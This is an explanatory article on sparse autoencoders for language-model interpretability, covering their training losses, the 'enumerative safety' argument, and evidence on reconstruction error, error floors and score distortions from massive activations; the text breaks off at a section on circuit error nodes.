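# Sparse autoencoder evaluations and the gap between learned features and model computation

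## What a sparse autoencoder does and why people hoped to list a model's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs. Two papers made SAEs popular in 2023. Part of their appeal was safety, since anyone with a full list of what a model represents could search it for dangerous entries. Whether SAEs can supply such a list is an empirical question.

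### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers per token, called the token's activation. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers, since each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

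These vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can read one directly. The obvious first step is to check what makes each neuron in the network respond, which sometimes works but often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

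A direction is a better candidate for the unit of meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and a feature's strength is how far the activation extends in that direction. When several features are present, their contributions add up. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues give the standard statement of the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They point out that the features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, and that only the last step, representing them as directions, is linear.

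The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any. For the safety argument, a feature needs to be a variable that the model itself represents or uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A unit of an SAE, called a latent, is a different thing. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes that latents correspond to the model's own variables, though this still needs to be tested.

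Neurons can mix unrelated things because a language model plausibly needs far more features than it has dimensions. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for a huge number that are almost at right angles. Using these directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed it in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with their directions no longer all at right angles.

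The drawback is interference, because an active feature looks like a faint version of each of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, though, and a nonlinear step can remove faint false signals, so for rare features the benefit outweighs the interference. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the early layers of real language models, where several neurons together represented the phrase "social security" and each also fired on unrelated phrases.

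### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reduces the motivation for SAEs to four assumptions: networks compute features, each feature is a one-dimensional direction, features add, and only a few are active at once. Under these assumptions, finding the features is an older mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a fairly weak method for solving it. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it works with billions of data points, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find things in the activations that the model itself cannot access.

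The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent and measures how strongly the activation points in the direction that this latent detects. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a latent contributes to the rebuilt activation, and all the columns together form the dictionary. Its width, the number of latents, usually exceeds the number of dimensions of $x$ many times over. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

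$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. $S(z)$ penalizes codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. Some variants add a small third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

A made-up example with three dimensions and four latents shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (2.0,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$. For simplicity, each latent detects the same direction it writes, every encoder bias is −0.2, and the decoder bias is zero. The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

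| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.12 | −1.32 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.8 times the direction of latent 1 to 0.1 times the direction of latent 2 and gets $\hat{x} = (1.8,\ 0.1,\ 0)$. The reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.2, −0.1), and its squared length is 0.09. If $S(z)$ is the sum of the latent values (the L1 norm) and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sparsity term adds 0.19, for a loss of 0.28. Two latents fired on this token. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token, measured over many tokens, and a lower L0 means a sparser code.

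Latent 1 came out at 1.8 even though the activation extends 2.0 in its direction. The negative bias helps to remove weak, probably spurious signals, but it also subtracts the same amount from strong, real ones. The L1 penalty shrinks values too, because it penalizes a latent's size as well as its being active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, identify this shrinkage as a main reason why the original design copies activations poorly. If we instead remove the bias and set any value below 0.5 to zero, latent 1 keeps its full 2.0, latent 2 becomes zero, and the squared error is 0.10. The copy is about as accurate as before but uses half as many latents.

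The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with L1 zeroes negative values and adds the sum of the latent values to the loss.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, and replaces this rule with a fixed threshold after training.
- JumpReLU zeroes each latent below its own learned threshold, leaves it unchanged above, and adds the number of active latents to the loss.

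Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced TopK for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They liked that it lets the researcher set L0, the number of active latents per token, directly. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) thought a fixed number per token was too rigid. Their SAE divides a total number of active latents among the tokens in a batch, and it used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

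All of these losses reward reconstructing the activations accurately with few active latents. None of them includes a concept, a label or the model's output. If the latents match the model's features, it is because the four assumptions were right, and training doesn't test those assumptions.

### The enumeration argument

The case for a complete list of features goes back to a section on strategy in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to showing this. As Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams*, machine learning normally deals in averages over a known distribution of inputs, while the worry here is the worst case on inputs unlike any that the testers tried. With a complete list, researchers could check features instead of inputs. A model has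 a limited number of features but endlessly many possible inputs, so a claim that holds for every feature would cover the model's behaviour even on inputs that nobody has thought of. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody knew to look for.

Elhage and colleagues write in a note that confirming the list has no entry for deception is too crude a check. Any model that represents the world will represent deception, because people deceive each other and write about it. They would like to claim instead that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, meaning the groups of connected features that carry out particular computations. The list is therefore a starting point, and somebody still has to trace what each worrying feature does.

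Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call the goal "enumerative safety" and describe it as an ambitious dream. Olah presents the complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over", but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative and sees a significant chance that the whole direction won't work.

Superposition makes a model's features hard to list. Without it, one could go through the neurons, or find one interpretable direction, remove it, and search what remains. But when features are in superposition, removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues described three possible solutions: train models that have no superposition, recover the feature directions from an ordinary model after training, or combine the two approaches.

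Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up on this approach. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore predicts text better when the neuron responds to two contexts. The remaining option was to recover the directions after training, which is what an SAE attempts.

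Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah break the argument into premises, but with SAE latents as the entries on the list it needs at least four:

1. The list is complete. A missing feature, perhaps one for a rare concept, could be the dangerous one.
2. The list is the same whoever makes it. If two SAEs trained on the same model yield different dictionaries, the absence of an entry from one of them proves little.
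3. Each latent fires whenever its concept is present. Otherwise a silent "deception" latent is no evidence that the model is not representing deception.
4. The latents are what the model computes with. A latent could track a pattern that is present in the activations but that later layers ignore.

Completeness also depends on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, that a model's whole computation consists of such directions. Agreement between lists requires only that two honest attempts to list the features of one model give similar results. The enumeration argument doesn't need universality, the idea that different models learn the same features. Olah discusses universality and quotes the view, from earlier work, that its failure would be survivable because researchers could still study the few models that matter most.

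These conditions are demanding because the conclusion they support is a guarantee. Much weaker conditions are enough for someone who uses an SAE to get ideas about a model and then checks them by other means.

### The first results

The two 2023 papers made the programme look feasible. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, and scored the latents automatically. GPT-4 described each latent from passages where it fired, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's values on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On average, the latents scored higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. Their lead was widest in early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller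 model they only tied with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no lead. The absolute scores were also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

They also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour, using sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Editing a few latents changed the name the model predicted, and this took fewer edits than it did with principal components. This is some evidence that the latents are related to what the model computes.

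Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely. One member of the team rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

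The main example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second model, which differed only in its random starting point, yielded a latent whose values correlated with the first's at 0.91. These checks come close to testing the premises of the enumeration argument, and the latent did well on most of them. However, it did not fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic latent fired there instead. "Towards Monosemanticity" also acknowledges that its detailed examples were chosen because they were easy to analyse.

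SAEs grew quickly, and by mid-2024 Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. An SAE lists fewer features than it has latents, because some latents are dead, meaning they have stopped firing altogether. In the GPT-4 SAE, 7% of latents were dead. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### Measuring without a ground truth

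In a toy network, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check whether an SAE recovers them. A real language model has no known list of features to check against, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that an SAE of unlimited width would return.

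Early work gave reasons to doubt that SAEs could list a model's features. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence, though not proof, that there is no single correct decomposition. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but its dictionary would reveal nothing about the model. Reconstruction and sparsity alone therefore can't identify the true features, if they exist.

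Researchers therefore still relied on proxies in 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) attributes this to the lack of ground truth and describes the proxies used in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Some test whether a language model can predict from a description where a latent fires, and others test whether editing a few latents changes one attribute without changing related ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating one kind of success as evidence of another. An SAE can recover a known structure, find latents that people can describe, identify what the model computes or be useful on a task without doing the others.

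Several proxies depend on linear probes, a much older tool. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, using labelled examples of a concept. It learns a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$, and turns $w \cdot x + b$ into a probability that the concept is present in the activation vector $x$. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A k-sparse probe uses at most k of the available units and gives the rest zero weight. Trying every set of k units takes too long, so a common shortcut is to score each unit by how much its average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keep the top k, and train the classifier on those. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons. The same method used on latents is called an SAE probe, and high accuracy at small k suggests that the dictionary has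 one or a few latents for the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general if its negative examples are random words. A more worrying problem is that a probe can show that information is available, but not whether the model uses it in that form. Olah gives the example of an image model that builds its dog-head detector from earlier detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on that earlier layer will find a "dog head" direction before the model has combined those parts.

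The most direct proxy, which needs no labels, is to replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts. Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, rose from 25 to 40, and they concluded that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in the layer.

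## What the reconstruction leaves out and what that costs the model

The enumeration argument requires a complete list of features, but the dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues did not capture everything that Pythia-70M uses. So it matters how much a reconstruction misses, what it misses, and whether a wider SAE would capture it.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest score looks only at the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the average squared reconstruction error by the total variance of the activations:

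$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that returned the mean for every token would score 1, and a perfect reconstruction would score 0. Many papers report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU, so an FVU of 0.2 appears as 80%.

FVU treats an error of a given length the same in every direction, although later layers may depend heavily on one direction and not at all on another. The splice cost accounts for this because it is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 in Pythia-70M was a splice cost of ln 40 − ln 25, or 0.47.

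It is hard to tell from a number like 0.47 whether an SAE is any good. Many papers therefore rescale the splice cost, taking as the worst case the loss after setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

This score is still in use, for instance in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). Its weakness is that it measures the damage from the SAE relative to the damage from setting the activation to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation zeroed, and 2.2 with the SAE in place. The SAE adds 0.2 out of a possible 10, so it scores 98%. If zeroing the activation had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same 0.2 increase would score 93%. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so the loss rises sharply and even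 a poor reconstruction scores well. An increase of 0.2 is not small, since it raises perplexity by 22%.

Gao and colleagues showed how misleading the score can be. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as a language model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

The compute figure, by contrast, exaggerates the damage, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. But it does compare the damaged model with one that somebody might use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports measurements that allow a similar comparison between open models. On the same Wikipedia text, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97 and Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of the size, had a loss of 3.19. Inserting an SAE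 with 16,384 latents at the larger model's middle layer raised its loss to 3.20, so reconstructing a single layer cancelled its whole advantage over the smaller model. This SAE was small and had little training, and a better one would raise the loss less.

### Would a wider dictionary fix it?

If the missing part were simply a matter of too few latents, the error should shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. With n latents in the dictionary and k active on each token, the normalized squared error was approximately

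$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\, +\, 0.26 \ln k\, -\, 0.017 \ln n\, -\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32\, -\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on n, the number of latents. With k = 128 active latents, widening the dictionary from one million latents to 16 million reduces the first term from about 0.10 to 0.055, while the second stays at 0.18. The total therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.23, and by this formula no number of latents would bring it below 0.18. Allowing more active latents lowers this limit slightly but makes the code less sparse. The formula applies only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

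Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on reconstruction error, but their fits were much better with one. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case. Larger SAEs could reduce the error from such noise only so slowly that, over the range of sizes tested, the decline would be hard to distinguish from a constant. So the formula is good evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence of how well an enormous SAE would reconstruct activations.

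They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as the SAE gets wider. This makes it harder to list the features of the most capable models, whatever the error floor turns out to be.

If the floor is noise that doesn't affect the model's computation, a list of features can omit it and still be complete. If it is information that the model uses but that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, no SAE will produce a complete list.

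### Linear and nonlinear error

In Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the error itself is the object of study. They took SAEs that others had already trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models, and collected about 247,000 activations. For each activation they computed the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then asked how much of it a linear function of the original activation could predict:

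$$\|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The vector $a$ predicts only the size of the error on a given token. The matrix $B$ predicts the error itself, including its direction, which is harder. Both were fitted by least squares on 150,000 of the activations and tested on the rest.

The size of the error was very predictable. Across SAEs, $a$ accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance in squared error size, and the headline figure is above 90%. Except in the first few layers, the full activation predicted error size much better than the token's identity, the activation's length, or the model's loss on that token did, so the predictability was not just due to some words being hard to reconstruct. The matrix $B$ accounted for about half of the error vector, ranging from 15 to 72% across SAEs.

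The fixed linear map $B$ can recover half of what the SAE dropped, probably because the SAE had no latents to spare for it. Suppose the activations have three dimensions and the dictionary contains nothing that points along the third. The error then always includes the activation's third coordinate, and $B$ only has to copy it. Other errors are not linear in the activation. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 loses 0.3 when the activation extends by 0.3 in its direction, but loses nothing when the activation extends by 0 or 2.0.

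Engels and colleagues therefore split the error in two. The linear error is $Bx$, and the nonlinear error is the rest, $e - Bx$. To see how much of the activation remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction, they computed

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that $\hat{x} + Bx$ accounts for. They followed this quantity as the dictionaries grew. In the middle layers they examined, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed roughly constant across a wide range of widths as long as L0 was fixed. All the improvement from adding latents came out of the linear error. In other layers the nonlinear part did seem to shrink somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

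One interpretation divides the error into features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, dense structure that no sparse dictionary could learn, and mistakes that the SAE introduces. Under this interpretation, the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes.

To test the idea on data with known features, they used SAE reconstructions in place of the original activations. They then hid some latents, added noise before or after the encoding step, and checked whether the method could distinguish these cases. It did so quite well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the added noise and their estimates of it. The same test on sums of random vectors did not give the expected results, so the method depends on activations having the kind of geometry that SAEs find in them.

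Further experiments support a real difference between linear and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues found modest gaps when they trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, so a dictionary of the same width had a much narrower range of text to cover. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones and left less linear error, as one would expect if linear error comes largely from having too few latents. A medical dictionary is of limited use for a safety guarantee, which would need a dictionary that covers whatever the model might do.

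The nonlinear error affects the model. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction in turn, each reduced the extra loss caused by splicing the reconstruction into the model, roughly in proportion to the part's size. A stronger encoding algorithm, which kept the dictionary fixed and searched for better latent values on each activation, cut the total FVU by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part.

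They also found that wide SAEs have large errors on much the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gives a good prediction of a much larger SAE's error. Widening an SAE therefore mostly shrinks its errors without changing where they occur, which is discouraging if the tokens with the largest errors are the ones a safety researcher cares about.

### Do the errors do more damage than random ones?

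The drop in a model's performance when a reconstruction is spliced in doesn't separate the effect of the error's size from the effect of its direction. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested the two separately, using existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original. If the SAE's errors were just noise, the two substitutions should have disturbed the model about equally.

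Gurnee compared the effect of replacing a residual stream activation with the SAE's reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. He measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It registers changes that the loss can miss, since the probability of the right token may stay the same while the probabilities of the others change. The reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random vector did. The gap remained after correcting for the shrinkage of latent values, and also when the activation was replaced at only one token. Gurnee called the errors pathological. If he was right, training an SAE to lower its squared error would not reliably make it more faithful to the model.

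The weakness in Gurnee's comparison is its choice of random errors, which were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a model may be insensitive to a push in a direction its activations never take. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported evidence for this in an interim study that did not test SAE errors. They pushed activations by growing amounts and recorded when the output began to change. Small pushes hardly changed GPT-2's output, as though the model were correcting for noise. Directions chosen uniformly at random disturbed the output much less than directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so Heimersheim and Mendel concluded that uniform directions make a poor baseline.

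Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replied directly in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They found a flaw in the earlier interim study, which had pushed each activation towards another one, adding part of the other activation and subtracting part of the original. The subtraction does considerable damage by itself, and an SAE's error doesn't necessarily subtract anything from the original. (Heimersheim has since added a note to the interim report expressing less confidence in some of its results.) Lee and Heimersheim's new baseline instead adds a step of the right length in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations. These can be real activations or random vectors with matching covariance, and the choice made little difference.

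With this baseline, most of Gurnee's gap closed. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the random errors were about equally harmful. They matched less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say the differences between layers still need explaining. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of features, some added and some subtracted. If an SAE's error contains real features that the dictionary missed, we would expect it to disturb the model as much as such a mixture does. The reply therefore explains the errors' effect on the model but doesn't reduce it.

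Lee and Heimersheim also examined end-to-end SAEs, whose training directly penalizes changes in the model's output. These SAEs tend to have large squared errors but do little damage to the model, so squared error and damage can be only loosely connected. Pushing activations along their latents' directions moved the output no more than it did with ordinary SAEs. Therefore, even if splicing in an SAE's reconstruction does little damage, that does not prove that the individual latents are variables the model uses.

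### One direction that dominates the score

Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Delisle and Tan found an extreme case of this that distorts FVU. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten open models, with 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as dimensions.

The distortion starts with massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. The model's early layers produce them, and they help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Only about 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 have these activations, but because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, a few huge values can account for most of it. In the middle layers of the ten models, the first principal component alone accounted for between 70 and 99.9% of all variance.

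Let $w$ be the share of variance along this dominant direction. The overall score is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, because most of the penalty for error lies there. The first term nearly vanishes, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

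In GPT-2, about 97% of the variance at that layer lies in the dominant direction, and everything else the model represents there shares the remaining 3%. The SAE leaves only about 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but this is a much larger share of the 3% that could distinguish one ordinary piece of text from another. Delisle and Tan measured that share at 14.1%, using unrounded figures.

For Qwen-2.5-7B the difference is far greater, as their measurements show:

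| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | FVU, total | FVU, rest | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE has by far the lowest total FVU of the five, explaining 99.96% of the variance, and the Gemma SAE has the highest. But the Qwen SAE misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, more than any of the others. Splicing it into its model also degrades predictions more than splicing in the Gemma SAE does. Comparing SAEs across models by total variance explained would therefore rank these two in the wrong order.

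Some earlier figures remain valid. Delisle and Tan found almost no distortion in several SAEs released by other groups, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Engels and colleagues used. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 also avoid the distortion, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training. When Delisle and Tan scored one of those SAEs on the original activations, FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU; on the rescaled activations, it was 1.03 times the total. For Qwen Scope, released in 2026, the ratio was about 99 on unfiltered text, but removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths brought it close to 1. So a reported FVU means little unless the researchers also describe how they rescaled and filtered their activations.

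### Different latents for the same direction

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by importance. A common method is to set one latent to zero, measure how much the loss rises, and rank all latents by the result. In GPT-2, removing a single latent can raise perplexity by 17%. Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents are often missing from other SAEs trained on the same model with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They called a latent shared if some latent in the other dictionary pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

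The explanation is a piece of geometry. Suppose the activation extends 10 units along the dominant direction and nothing else is present, so in two dimensions it is (10, 0). One latent pointing in exactly that direction could reconstruct it. So could two latents that point 60 degrees to either side, at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 10:

$$10 \cdot (0.5,\ 0.87) + 10 \cdot (0.5,\ -0.87) = (10,\ 0)$$

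Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for latents that share the job of reconstructing a single direction. Each tile points partly along that direction and partly sideways, and the reconstruction is exact when the sideways parts cancel. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sideways parts can point almost anywhere, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how large their values are, so all the solutions that stay within the limit have the same training loss. The SAE's seed determines which one it learns.

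The same arithmetic explains why tiles look so important. Removing one of the two latents changes the reconstruction to (5, −8.7) or (5, 8.7), which halves the dominant part and leaves a large sideways error that nothing cancels. To check which of these changes raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution and left the dominant direction intact. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the rise in loss. The rise is real, but it comes mostly from disrupting the cancellation between latents inside the SAE, so we can learn little from it about any variable that the language model uses.

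Tiles make up only about 1% of the latents in each dictionary, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers look. In GPT-2, leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 5.5% to 70%, without any retraining. The method of removal also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with another of its typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top latents matched across seeds. With the same change, only 27.5% matched in Pythia-1.4B, so setting latents to zero can't fully explain the low match rate.

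Older SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly avoid this problem. The pair of latents above needs values that add up to 20, whereas a single aligned latent needs only 10, so the L1 penalty is larger for the pair. Among ReLU SAEs with that penalty, 95 to 100% of the top 50 latents had counterparts in every model tested. Adding a similar penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the figure from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and accuracy by less than 1%. TopK and JumpReLU became popular partly because they avoid the shrinkage that the same L1 penalty causes.

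### Taking the direction out first

Delisle and Tan propose bypassing the dominant direction. They subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. This preserves the model's attention sinks without using SAE latents to represent them. It frees many latents on the affected tokens, where a standard SAE in GPT-2 used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions that overlap with the dominant one.

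In every model where important latents had been less reproducible than ordinary ones, bypass raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Accuracy improved most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the error outside the dominant direction fell by a third and the splice cost fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the error fell by less than 5% and the splice cost by at most about 11%. Some of the gain comes from the extra number bypass stores for each token, but most of it remained when Delisle and Tan gave the SAE one fewer active latent to compensate.

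People who already have an SAE can get much of the benefit by excluding latents that overlap with the dominant direction from their rankings. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, this also selected latents that were better for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and used them to try to switch each model's preference between "is" and "are". They never succeeded with the original ranking, but after filtering they succeeded 9% of the time in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

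Bypass corrects a misleading score and a misleading ranking, and it makes a better SAE in a model like Qwen, but it doesn't solve the completeness problem. Even with bypass, the SAEs left between 11 and 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Bypass also did little to make ordinary latents more consistent between seeds. Only 44 to 68% of them had a counterpart in another run, so most of the general disagreement between seeds has some other cause. Accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than a percentage point on average.

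### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers who trace circuits can't ignore the reconstruction error, because their graphs have to add up. In sparse feature circuits, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, the researcher rewrites each activation as the sum of its active latents and an error term:

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

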